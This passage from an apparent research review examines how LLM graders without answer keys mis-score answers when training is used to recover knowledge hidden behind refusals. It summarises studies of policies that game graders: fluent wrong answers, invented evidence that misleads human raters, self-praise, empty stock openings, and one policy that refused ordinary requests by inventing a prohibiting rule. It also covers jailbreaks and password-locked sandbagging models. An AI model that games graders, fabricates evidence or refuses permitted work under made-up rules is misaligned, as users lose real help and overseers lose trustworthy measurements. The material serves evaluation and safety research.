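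| Claude Opus 5.5 | Neither | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Key | 10.3% | 16.6% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | Looked-up material | 30.1% | 40.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Neither | 45.7% | 41.1% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Key | 17.0% | 7.3% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Looked-up material | 25.6% | 44.5% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Neither | 58.0% | 22.4% | 62.1% |

With the answer key, Claude Opus 5.5 made almost no errors. With the looked-up material, it rejected a third of the correct answers, but the accuracy it reported was within half a point of the true figure because it also accepted about as many wrong answers. The looked-up material helped it very little, because at most eight passages can't confirm a median that depends on dozens or hundreds of papers.

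The small graders made many mistakes even with the key, and without it they did little better than chance. They did worst on the setup in which Qwen3-14B answered from memory. Only 4.2 percent of those answers were correct, but both small graders ranked that setup first of the six, and Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3 percent of the wrong answers. A policy trained to reveal suppressed knowledge also answers from memory, so this is the most worrying of the six results for an evaluator with a weak grader. However, solar-cell statistics are unusually hard to check by reading, and the graders' error rates would probably be lower for questions about well-known facts.

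Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how a reference answer affects grading on short factual questions, each with one correct answer. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of wrong answers the grader catches and the share of correct answers it accepts. Chance is 0.5. On 500 pairs from HaluEval QA, a collection of questions with correct and invented answers, the grader scored 0.645 with neither a source nor a reference, 0.852 with the background text that contained the answer, and 0.919 with the reference answer. Two repeat runs with the reference answer gave 0.922 and 0.920.

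Kumar and colleagues point out that part of that advantage arises because a correct answer often repeats the reference, which makes it easy to accept. The gain over the background text was smaller for wrong answers, of which the grader caught 88.2 percent with the reference and 85.0 percent with the text. The run was exploratory, and all three authors work for a company called Hosho.

Graders without a reference answer often give wrong answers too much credit, as Kranti and Vajjala (2026) found in tests across three languages in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*. Adding a reference reversed as many as 85 percent of the verdicts in some settings, and human labels generally supported the changes. Not all graders are generous. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected nearly a third of the correct solar-cell answers, and the HaluEval grader, without help, flagged 54 percent of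 the correct answers it was given.

A reference also helps more when the grader has clear instructions for using it. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven open models on choosing the response that people preferred. Their accuracy was 73.7 percent without a reference. With an answer from the stronger GPT-4o as the reference, it was 74.0 to 74.8 percent under older instructions and 79.1 percent under new ones that explained how to compare the responses with the reference. These tests measure agreement with people's preferences, which depend only partly on correctness.

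### When a reference misleads

A correct reference can make a grader less accurate if the task has many acceptable answers. Kumar and colleagues had a grader look for errors in news summaries, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.769 when it could read the original article. Adding a correct human-written summary lowered this to 0.618. The grader began to flag true sentences that the reference summary left out, and the share of correct sentences it flagged rose from 31 to 70 percent. A procedure can also have several workable versions, so a grader given one expert's version may reject another that would work.

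A reference can also be wrong. MT-Bench, a widely used test of chat models, came with reference answers written by GPT-4. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked 40 of these in mathematics and reasoning and found that 15 had a wrong result or invalid reasoning. They also put mistakes into correct references and measured how well graders agreed with human experts, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, graders reached 0.69 with correct references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the faulty ones. With a reference for an unrelated question they reached 0.50, slightly higher than with none. The faulty references mainly caused false rejections, because correct answers no longer matched them.

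Graders sometimes overrule a reference that they recognise as wrong, as Krumdick and colleagues observed. This helps when the grader is right. But *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), which swapped correct references for incorrect ones, found that verdicts became unreliable whenever the reference conflicted with what the grader had learned. A grader with a common misconception might likewise overrule an expert's key on a specialised subject.

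The question itself can mislead a grader. *QEDBENCH* (2026) tested graders on university-level proofs, including some of false statements. Human graders gave zero to a set of "proofs" of one such statement, while model graders rewarded the invented steps. On another flawed problem, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview accepted the premise and so marked down the better answer for showing that part of the statement was untrue.

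### Judging a problem that the grader can't solve

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A student who can't solve x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 0 can put in x = 2, get 8 − 24 + 22 − 6 = 0, and confirm that 2 is a solution. The date of an obscure treaty can't be checked this way, so a person who doesn't know it can only judge whether a proposed date sounds plausible.

Krumdick and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that graders need to know the answer. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions, to which the team added 40 corrected MT-Bench questions. Six models answered all 200, and the professionals marked their responses. Five of the models then acted as graders, so the team could compare how well each one graded questions it had answered correctly and questions it had not. Without a reference answer, GPT-4o's agreement with the professionals' marks (kappa) was 0.46 on questions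 it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the others. Kappa fell from 0.61 to 0.13 for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 0.48 to 0.03 for Phi-4.

When GPT-4o received a correct human reference, its kappa on the questions it had failed was 0.81, so the responses were gradable and what it had lacked was the answer. This is evidence against the idea that questions a model fails are harder for anyone to grade. An older study, *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), likewise found that models could grade accurately with a reference after answering the question wrongly themselves. The samples are small, however, and the 0.16 has a margin of 0.14 either way.

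A reference answer written by the grader itself is not a substitute for an answer key. When GPT-4o had to pick the correct response from a pair, seeing its own answer first raised its kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it could answer and lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it couldn't. Its own answer seems to have reinforced its existing judgment, right or wrong. Graders also accepted more wrong answers from themselves than from other models, which is a reason not to use a copy of the policy as its grader.

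A similar pattern appears in mathematics, where checking should be easiest. *From Calculation to Adjudication* found that harder problems were also harder to judge, and that graders tended to favour stronger models' answers even when they were wrong. Graders may be responding to signs of competent work, which appear in a strong model's wrong answers as well as its correct ones.

There is also evidence that a grader can find errors without knowing the answer. In one of the six solar-cell setups, Qwen3-14B answered by querying a database. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 46.6 percent of this setup's wrong answers when it saw only the question and answer, and 26.0 percent when it could also read the queries and their results. For example, it noticed that a query had computed a mean where the question asked for a median, an error it could spot without knowing the median.

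This kind of checking works when a mistake can be detected from the text alone, but many factual mistakes can't be. When Kumar and colleagues added a detector for internal contradictions to a grader that had no access to the source, the share of errors it found fell from 65 to 30 percent, because the wrong answers were internally consistent even though they contradicted the source.

So a grader can often catch a broken calculation in a subject where it has little knowledge, but it may not be able to tell a wrong temperature from the right one in a smooth paragraph. This is a problem for measuring suppressed knowledge, because the grader is least reliable on facts it hasn't learned, including any that the policy has.

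### Correcting for known errors

Kranti and Vajjala recommend calibrating a grader on a sample with references before using it without them. An evaluator who has measured both error rates can then turn the earlier formula round:

p = (share accepted − false acceptance rate) / (1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate)

For the 100 mathematics answers, this gives (0.48 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.40, the true share. It also recovers the true accuracy of about 20 percent from every row of the solar-cell table, since those rates come from the same answers. On new answers, the correction depends on how accurate the rates are, and small errors matter more when the grader is weak. If the estimated false acceptance rate were two percentage points too high, the corrected accuracy with Claude Opus 5.5 grading without a key would fall from about 20 to 18 percent. With Qwen3-14B as the grader, it would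 fall to about 6 percent, because Qwen3-14B accepts right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate, so the formula divides by a very small number.

Estimating a low false acceptance rate also takes many wrong answers. If a grader rejects all of 60 wrong answers, the 95 percent upper limit on its false acceptance rate is still about 5 percent. For a hazardous subject, the sample would usually have to come from a harmless related subject, as with the journal articles on ordinary chemistry, and the grader's false acceptance rate may differ between the two. The rate may also change once a policy starts to adapt its answers to the grader.

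## How does training turn grader errors into confident wrong answers?

A grader's error rates are measured on a particular set of answers, and they may not hold once training changes the answers the policy gives. If the grader often accepts a certain kind of mistake, training can increase that mistake from a small part of the policy's output to most of it, even though the grader hasn't changed.

### Where training is heading

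Training balances the score against the KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy. For a single question, let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting policy gives answer y, π(y) its probability after training, and r(y) the answer's average score. Training looks for the policy that maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π₀(y)]

where both sums run over all possible answers. The first sum is the average score, the second is the KL divergence from the starting policy, and the coefficient β sets the price of that divergence.

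To find the maximum, define a new set of probabilities

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the first expression turns it into

β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π*(y)]

The first term doesn't depend on the trained policy. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. The best policy is therefore π*, and an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward / β). In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) set a fixed limit on divergence from the old policy instead of penalizing it, and get a solution of the same form.

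In this formula too, an answer's probability after training depends on how often the starting policy gives it and how the grader scores it, not on whether it is correct. An answer that the starting policy never gives stays at zero probability, however high its score would be. Training multiplies the ratio of two answers' probabilities by exp[(r₁ − r₂) / β], so if the grader scores a right and a wrong answer equally, their ratio stays the same.

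### Two models with nearly the same curve

Suppose two models have learned to refuse school geometry questions, and each refuses half the time. Their other answers are either correct, fluent but wrong (a tidy derivation concluding that a hexagon's angles sum to 900 degrees), or plainly wrong (a bare incorrect number). Model B knows less geometry than Model A and gives more fluent wrong answers. The same grader scores both, and β is 0.2. All the starting numbers are invented.

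| Kind of answer | Average acceptance | exp(acceptance / 0.2) | Model A before | Model A after | Model B before | Model B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 | 90.0 | 10% | 50.4% | 2% | 11.1% |
| Fluent but wrong | 0.85 | 70.1 | 10% | 39.3% | 18% | 77.6% |
| Plainly wrong | 0.30 | 4.5 | 30% | 7.5% | 30% | 8.3% |
| Refusal | 0 | 1 | 50% | 2.8% | 50% | 3.1% |

For Model A's correct answers, the product is 0.10 × 90.0 = 9.0. Model A's four products add up to about 17.9, so correct answers account for 50.4 percent of the total.

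Model A's mean score rises from 0.265 to 0.810 and Model B's from 0.261 to 0.784, but Model A is right half the time and Model B about one time in nine. An evaluator who sees only the scores would conclude that the two models know about the same amount of geometry. Other statistics an evaluator might monitor are also similar for the two models. Refusals fall to about 3 percent in both, and the KL divergence from the starting policy is 1.17 for Model A and 1.13 for Model B.

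Training brought out knowledge in both models, since each gives about five times as many correct answers as before. The gain came mainly from removing refusals and plain mistakes. The ratio of correct answers to fluent errors rose only by a factor of exp(0.25), or 1.28, because the grader's scores for the two differ by just 0.05. Model B went from nine fluent errors per correct answer to seven.

Training also raised the grader's false acceptance rate. Excluding refusals, the grader accepted 51 percent of Model B's wrong answers before training and 80 percent afterwards, because more of them were fluent. An evaluator who corrected the final score with the pre-training rate would estimate that 77 percent of Model B's attempted answers were correct, when the true figure is 11 percent. Evaluators therefore have to measure the grader's error rates on answers that the trained policy wrote.

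A real run may stop before it reaches this optimum, and real answers don't fall neatly into four groups. The problem still arises whenever the grader gives similar scores to correct answers and to some kind of wrong answer that the policy often produces.

### When more training makes answers worse

In the example, the grader accepts correct answers slightly more often than fluent errors, so weakening the penalty raises accuracy. With β at 0.05, Model A would be right 73 percent of the time and Model B 23 percent. If the grader instead accepted fluent errors more often than correct answers, at a rate of 0.95, and everything else stayed the same, weakening the penalty would lower accuracy. Model A would be right 40 percent of the time at β = 0.2, 27 percent at 0.05 and 8 percent at 0.02, which is below the 10 percent it started with. Its mean score would rise from 0.87 to 0.94 to 0.95 as β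 fell.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this kind of rise and fall on general instruction prompts. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for them. The team used its preferences between pairs of responses to train other reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised policies against these while tracking the score from the original 6-billion-parameter model. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in that score followed two formulas:

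- reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b ln d)
- best-of-n sampling: R = d × (a − b d)

In best-of-n sampling, an unchanged policy writes n answers and the grader picks the one it scores highest. The constants a and b depend on the grader. Roughly, a describes how fast the true score improves at first, and b how fast the grader's errors reduce that improvement. For reinforcement learning, the true score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the derivative is zero. The whole gain has disappeared at d = exp(a/b), about 2.7 times as far from the start. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

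Random grading errors alone would probably not produce the decline. Gao and colleagues consider a grader whose score is the true quality plus independent noise. They show that, under fairly simple assumptions about the noise, selecting for high scores partly selects for noise, so true quality rises less than the score does but keeps rising. For quality to fall, the errors must follow some pattern, such as high scores for one kind of wrong answer.

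Adding a KL penalty acted like stopping the run early. It did not give a better true score at any given distance from the starting policy, although the team warns that this may depend on the training settings. In principle, an evaluator could use the penalty to stop near the peak true score, but could not locate that peak without correct answers.

The distance that a policy can usefully travel also depends on how much the grader learned. Aouad and colleagues model this mathematically and find that the true gain can't exceed

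σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread in true quality among possible answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons that trained the grader, and p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this ceiling, and more data raises it slowly. Going from 100,000 relevant comparisons to a million adds about 9 percent. The square-root formula closely fitted experiments with prompts on code, mathematics and other topics, which again used a large reward model in place of people. The formula concerns graders trained on preferences, so it doesn't give a limit for a ready-made grader of chemistry answers. But a grader with little knowledge of a subject presumably can't support much optimisation there either.

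### Arithmetic with a convincing mistake

These curves are measured against a large reward model, which can also be wrong. Mathematics is a better test because researchers can hide the correct answers from the grader and use them to check the results afterwards.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The reward came from the models' own judgements, made without reference answers. The models had little room to reason before answering. The share of answers the grader accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while accuracy stayed at 20 percent. Removing refusals had raised accuracy in Models A and B, but Zhou's models had not learned to refuse the problems, so their accuracy could not rise that way.

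Requiring the grader to commit to its own answer before judging the policy's cut its false acceptance rate from 71.9 to 1.2 percent. Asking it only to recompute the answer made no difference. With the improved grading as the reward, the rate stayed at zero throughout training. This works when the grader can solve the problem. On questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer, Krumdick and colleagues found that seeing its own answer first made it a worse grader, so the method may not help with rare hazardous knowledge.

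A grader can accept even a very simple mistake. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reproduces a fluent solution in which a 1.5-billion-parameter policy adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter grader accepted it. In a control that rewarded true correctness instead, the same policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, whereas it had stayed flat under the grader. The policy was therefore able to improve, and the grader's reward held it back. A smaller policy did not clearly improve under either reward, so a flat accuracy curve isn't always caused by the grader.

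*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports similar failures in medicine and science, which are closer to hazardous knowledge. Models graded the answers against a rubric. Weak graders reported large gains that three stronger models did not confirm, and the gap grew as training continued. The weak graders gave full credit to answers that met only part of a requirement, counted points the answer only implied, and accepted text on roughly the right topic. A stronger grader reduced the problem but could not make up for gaps in the rubric. Graders preferred the trained policy when they used the rubric and the original model when they did not.

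False rejections can also shape a policy. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that systematic false rejections carry over to new questions. Where the graders wrongly rejected the same answers, the trained model learned to refuse.

### Invented evidence

People can also fail to notice when a policy has become more convincing without becoming more correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method in which a reward model imitates people's ratings. They used reading questions about long stories and programming problems, all with known answers. For each reading question, the policy chose between two options and argued for its choice. Human judges had three minutes per reading question and ten minutes per program.

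| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in human approval | False acceptance before | False acceptance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, the two easiest tests for each problem | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed with training. The evaluators did not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. Both versions of the policy invented evidence, but the original's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the trained policy supplied plausible statistics and quotations and argued consistently for one option. Its programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator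 thought of. One of them passed only 26.8 percent of the full set.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the errors from the model's activations. Their probe did no better than chance, although a similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs. This supports the worry that a probe for deliberate dishonesty can miss mistakes a policy learned because they were rewarded.

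In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll identify a serious flaw in the experiment's code. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the policy received only the first 482 during training, usually too little to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, switched to a newer policy and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose with the reward. The missing text was not the whole explanation, because when they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower but did not fall as the reward rose. They reran only the reading task with the general reward model, and did not repeat the human study.

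Wen and colleagues reply that many training systems truncate long texts, and that people with little time can't check a whole story either. The criticism still weakens the paper as evidence about ordinary RLHF. But the flawed version may be more relevant to measuring suppressed knowledge, where the grader also often can't check the facts and the policy may not have learned them, in which case honest answers earn little extra reward.

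### False certainty and unnecessary length

A grader that reasons in writing before it gives a score might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general chat and instruction prompts. They had no answer key, so they used the open model gpt-oss-120b as the standard. They trained Qwen3 models to imitate its 0-to-9 scores, then used these models as graders for three policies.

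Most policies trained against graders that did not reason eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own grader, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger graders delayed the decline, but even the 14-billion-parameter grader did not prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty.

Policies trained with reasoning graders appeared to succeed. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b also rose, slowly at first and then sharply after about 700 to 1,000 steps. The team read the answers and found that one policy, based on Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for a short essay about personal habits. It invented a rule that prohibited the request, made the refusal look like a finished answer, and added a favourable assessment of its own answer. All of the roughly 100 answers the team inspected used this strategy. gpt-oss-120b still didn't detect the strategy after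 the team rewrote its instructions to target it.

The strategy also worked on a different grader, GPT-4.1, which chose this policy's answers over those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 percent of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark. Agreement between a stronger grader and the training grader is therefore weak evidence of real improvement. This particular strategy would probably fail with harmfulness graders, which give refusals a score of zero, but a policy could also add invented context and self-praise to a false answer.

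The usual test of a grader, its agreement with a standard on a fixed set of answers, did not predict these outcomes. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, a 14-billion-parameter grader that used rubrics but did not reason scored 89.7, yet the true score of the policy trained against it still declined. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning grader scored only 85.9 but produced policies that gpt-oss-120b rated highly. Another 4-billion-parameter reasoning grader, which had not learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, scored 85.1, and its policies showed the usual decline in true score.

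Self-praise also appeared in early experiments for *AdvancedIF* (2025), a study of how well models follow detailed instructions. The policy began adding claims that its answer met every requirement, and the grader accepted them. Adding two grading criteria that checked for such tricks solved the problem in that setting. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists self-praise, flattery and excessive length as typical exploits of rubric graders. Lambert notes that in chat training, preference data can reward a supportive or confident tone more than accuracy or appropriate doubt.

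Length is easy to exploit because many graders associate it with effort. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a reward model was trained on votes from a question-and-answer site, and the policy learned to write longer answers of lower quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, and reports that smaller models relied more on length. Correcting for length did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. An evaluator could count words to look for this exploit, but a constant word count wouldn't rule out invented details or false certainty.

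### Empty openings

Some exploits contain no answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports finding this when a training run collapsed. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only stock phrases that introduce a solution. The grader, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, kept accepting these phrases even though it was given the correct answer.

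The team then gave a range of graders ten empty responses, some just a single punctuation mark or a blank space. The questions covered mathematics and general reasoning, all with reference answers. On a set of questions from many subjects, the average false acceptance rate was 66.2 percent for Llama 3 70B, 51.4 percent for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, 10.4 percent for GPT-4o and 0.7 percent for Claude 4. Larger graders often had higher false acceptance rates than medium-sized ones. Letting the grader reason first, or taking a majority of several verdicts, did not reliably help. Hiding the question from the grader did, but this is possible only when the grader has a reference answer to compare with the response.

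Zhao and colleagues largely fixed the problem by training new graders on 20,000 additional responses, each cut off after its first sentence and labelled as wrong. The new graders accepted almost none of the ten empty responses and matched human judgments as closely as the original graders had. This is encouraging, but the exploit is unusually easy to fix because anyone who reads a few responses will notice it, whereas a fluent mistake in an unfamiliar subject is much harder to notice.

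### Which errors will a policy find?

Every grader has weaknesses, and a policy doesn't exploit them all. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether an evaluator can predict the first one before training starts. Their prediction uses a quantity they call *exposure*:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the pattern × grader's false acceptance rate for it

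In their experiments, the policy wrote 256 responses at each step. Suppose 4 percent of them contain an empty opening that the grader accepts 20 percent of the time, and 0.5 percent contain a claim of correctness that it accepts 90 percent of the time. The opening earns about 2.0 rewards per step and the claim about 1.2. The opening should therefore spread first, even though the grader is much better at rejecting it.

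The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems with seven different graders, all of which could see the correct answer. They looked for 14 patterns of empty or manipulative response. The policy almost never produced these by itself (19 times in 174,760 responses), so the team first fine-tuned it to produce each pattern at a chosen rate. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12. The false acceptance rate alone would have identified the first pattern in 6 of those runs, and the policy's starting rate alone would have identified it in 2.

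In further tests, the team recorded its predictions before training. With only two patterns added to the policy, the prediction was right in all six runs. In four other runs a rule blocked one pattern, and the prediction was right in three. Blocking the leading pattern in a run delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps before another took over. Exposure also explains why a more accurate grader can be the worse choice. One grader with 97.9 percent accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems. The model it came from had 93.3 percent accuracy but was exploited in one run, because it was less likely to accept the patterns the policy was producing.

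Exploitation happened only on hard problems, which the policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Because successes were rare on these problems, an accepted exploit received an advantage of about 1.7 to 2.0, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 for a success on an easy problem. A model that refuses most questions creates similar conditions because its successes are also rare.

The study covers one small policy, one subject and patterns the researchers already knew. Exposure also predicts only the first exploit, which in some runs was later replaced by a pattern with a higher false acceptance rate. But ordinary wrong answers may be more exposed than any of these patterns, because a policy produces them without special fine-tuning. If Lyu and colleagues' calculation applies to them, Model B's fluent errors would receive about 39 rewards per step at the start of training, and its correct answers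 about 5. In the main runs, every pattern that spread had an exposure of at least 1.92.

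## Does training restore hidden knowledge in harmless test cases?

An evaluator usually has no answer key for a hazardous subject, so they can't check whether a higher grader score means more correct answers. Researchers can check this in a *harmless stand-in task*, which uses a safe subject with an answer key. They measure how many questions a model gets right, make it refuse the subject, try to bring the answers back, and compare the result with the original accuracy. For example, if a model solves 90 of 100 algebra problems, learns to refuse them all, and solves 81 after the recovery attempt, the attempt has brought back nine-tenths of what the refusals hid.

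### Making a model refuse mathematics

*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used this design to test whether jailbreaks worsen the answers they elicit. The test questions were 1,000 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, harder competition problems from the MATH collection, and 1,000 multiple-choice biology questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge.

They induced refusal in three ways. The simplest was a standing instruction not to answer questions on the subject. The second was to fine-tune the model on examples of refusals. The third relied on the safety training a model already had. For this the team had GPT-4o write EvilMath, the harmful-sounding word problems that Panfilov and colleagues used to test their probes. The refusal rates on the mathematics problems, for three sizes of Llama 3.1 and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, were:

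| Source of the refusals | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Llama 405B | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 69.5% | 99.6% | 78.3% | – |
| Fine-tuning | 95.1% | 95.5% | – | – |
| Harmful rewording | – | – | – | 92.8% |

The team also checked that these changes had not damaged the models more generally. The 8-billion-parameter Llama answered 83.6 percent of social science and humanities questions correctly before it was fine-tuned to refuse mathematics, and 84.6 percent afterwards.

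Rewording a problem can make it harder, and a resulting wrong answer might be mistaken for damage from the jailbreak. To control for this, the team kept an EvilMath problem only if the model could solve its counterpart in UnicornMath, the set with harmless but equally odd themes. Llama 3.1 405B solved 95.1 percent of the GSM8K problems but only 52.0 percent of the UnicornMath ones, presumably before this filtering, so odd wording alone may have greatly reduced accuracy.

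### The cost in accuracy

Nikolić and colleagues call the share of accuracy that a model loses the *jailbreak tax*:

jailbreak tax = (base accuracy − recovered accuracy) / base accuracy

Base accuracy is the original model's accuracy, and recovered accuracy is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it did not refuse. If the original model gets 80 percent right and the jailbroken model gets 60 percent of its attempted answers right, the tax is (80 − 60)/80, or 25 percent. One sentence in the paper defines a successful jailbreak in mathematics as one that produces a numerically correct answer, which would make recovered accuracy 100 percent by definition. The formula and the results make sense only if success means any reply that isn't a refusal.

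The team tried eight methods of getting around the refusals, and the resulting loss of accuracy varied widely. On Llama 3.1 70B, the least damaging method had no measurable effect on accuracy in either subject. The original model solved 93.9 percent of the GSM8K problems, but after the most damaging method it solved only about 8 percent of those it attempted, a relative loss of 91 percent. The largest relative loss in the study was 92 percent.

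Fine-tuning the refusing model on ordinary questions with correct answers restored most of its accuracy in mathematics and biology. This also worked when the refusals had themselves come from fine-tuning. These results are good evidence that the refusals had hidden the ability rather than removed it. The model saw correct answers during this training, but before it was made to refuse it could already solve nearly all the GSM8K problems, so there was little left to teach it.

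How often a method got past refusals did not predict how good the answers were. On EvilMath, some methods got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99 percent of the time, but accuracy fell by as much as 26 percent. In one problem about a worker's pay, the model correctly found a difference of 20 kilograms in the harmless version. After a jailbreak, it gave detailed working for the harmful version but misapplied some of the pay rises and got 7. A grader that only checks for refusals would count this wrong answer as a success.

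The size of the model made little difference in this study, but newer results suggest that capability matters. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 percent of its accuracy on average, and Opus 4.6 with the most time to think lost 7.7 percent. The researchers, all at Anthropic, counted only the best of ten ways of asking for each jailbreak, so a less persistent user would probably see larger losses.

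Nearly all these methods change only the prompt, not the model's parameters. Reinforcement learning changes the parameters, so it could preserve more accuracy than a clumsy prompt, or it could replace correct answers with wrong ones that the grader scores highly. The jailbreak tax can measure the loss of accuracy from either prompting or training, but the figures for prompting don't predict the result for training.

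### Abilities hidden behind a password

An older study, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024), tested training directly. It hid abilities without using refusals, by fine-tuning models of about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The researchers could use the password to measure exactly how much ability was hidden, then try to recover it without the password.

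The main experiments covered four skills: writing programs, solving competition mathematics, explaining the mistake in a faulty program, and answering multiple-choice exam questions. Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on the first three, which need long answers. The exam questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from.

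The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, outperformed Llama 7B but fell short of what they could do with the password, and more demonstrations did not close the gap. An evaluator whose experts know less than the model could underestimate it in the same way. Demonstrations from one group of exam subjects also unlocked other groups, even when each group had its own password.

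The reinforcement learning experiments trained the locked models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, without demonstrations. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes, but only when the locked model's poor answers were sometimes right. It worked less well on competition mathematics, where the locked model imitated a weak model that almost never found a correct solution, so training had little to reinforce. Adding demonstrations of middling quality often produced high accuracy in fewer steps.

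Demonstrations were more reliable than judging the model's answers, but they are harder to use on a hazardous subject because somebody has to write them. Krasheninnikov (2024), one of the study's authors, draws a similarly cautious conclusion in his slides, *Stress-testing capability elicitation with password-locked models*. He treats the results as moderate evidence against a model successfully hiding an ability when evaluators have good demonstrations, and as weaker evidence when they can only judge its answers.

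Fine-tuning has since succeeded on a wider range of models. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Its own method, grafting, recovered between 94 and 101 percent of the gap between locked and unlocked performance, about the same as fine-tuning. But the paper leaves open whether grafting would work on a model that hides an ability without being trained to.

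### An experiment with four arms

Greenblatt and colleagues based the reinforcement learning reward on whether an answer was correct. To find out what is lost when a grader without an answer key supplies the reward, an experiment needs four models: the original model, the refusing model, the refusing model trained with an answer key, and the refusing model trained with reference-free grading. Both training runs should start from the same refusing model and use the same questions, number of steps and KL penalty, so that only the source of the reward differs. The researchers then score all four models on questions from neither training run, using an answer key that the grader never sees.

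The results for school algebra might look like this. All the numbers are invented.

| Model | Correct by the answer key | Accepted by the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 84% |
| Refusing | 4% | 5% |
| Trained with an answer key | 76% | 81% |
| Trained with reference-free grading | 42% | 90% |

The share of the lost accuracy that training recovers is

share recovered = (accuracy after training − accuracy while refusing) / (original accuracy − accuracy while refusing)

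Recovery is (76 − 4) / (80 − 4), or about 95 percent, with the answer key and (42 − 4) / (80 − 4), or 50 percent, with reference-free grading. Replacing the key with the grader therefore lowers recovery by 45 percentage points. An evaluator who had only the grader's verdicts would conclude the opposite, because the grader accepts more answers from the fourth model than from the original.

The third arm, training with the answer key, tests whether the grader caused the shortfall. If this arm had also reached only 42 percent, the cause would have been something both training runs share, such as a policy that never attempts the correct answer. If both runs had reached 76 percent, reference-free grading would have worked as well as the key in this subject.

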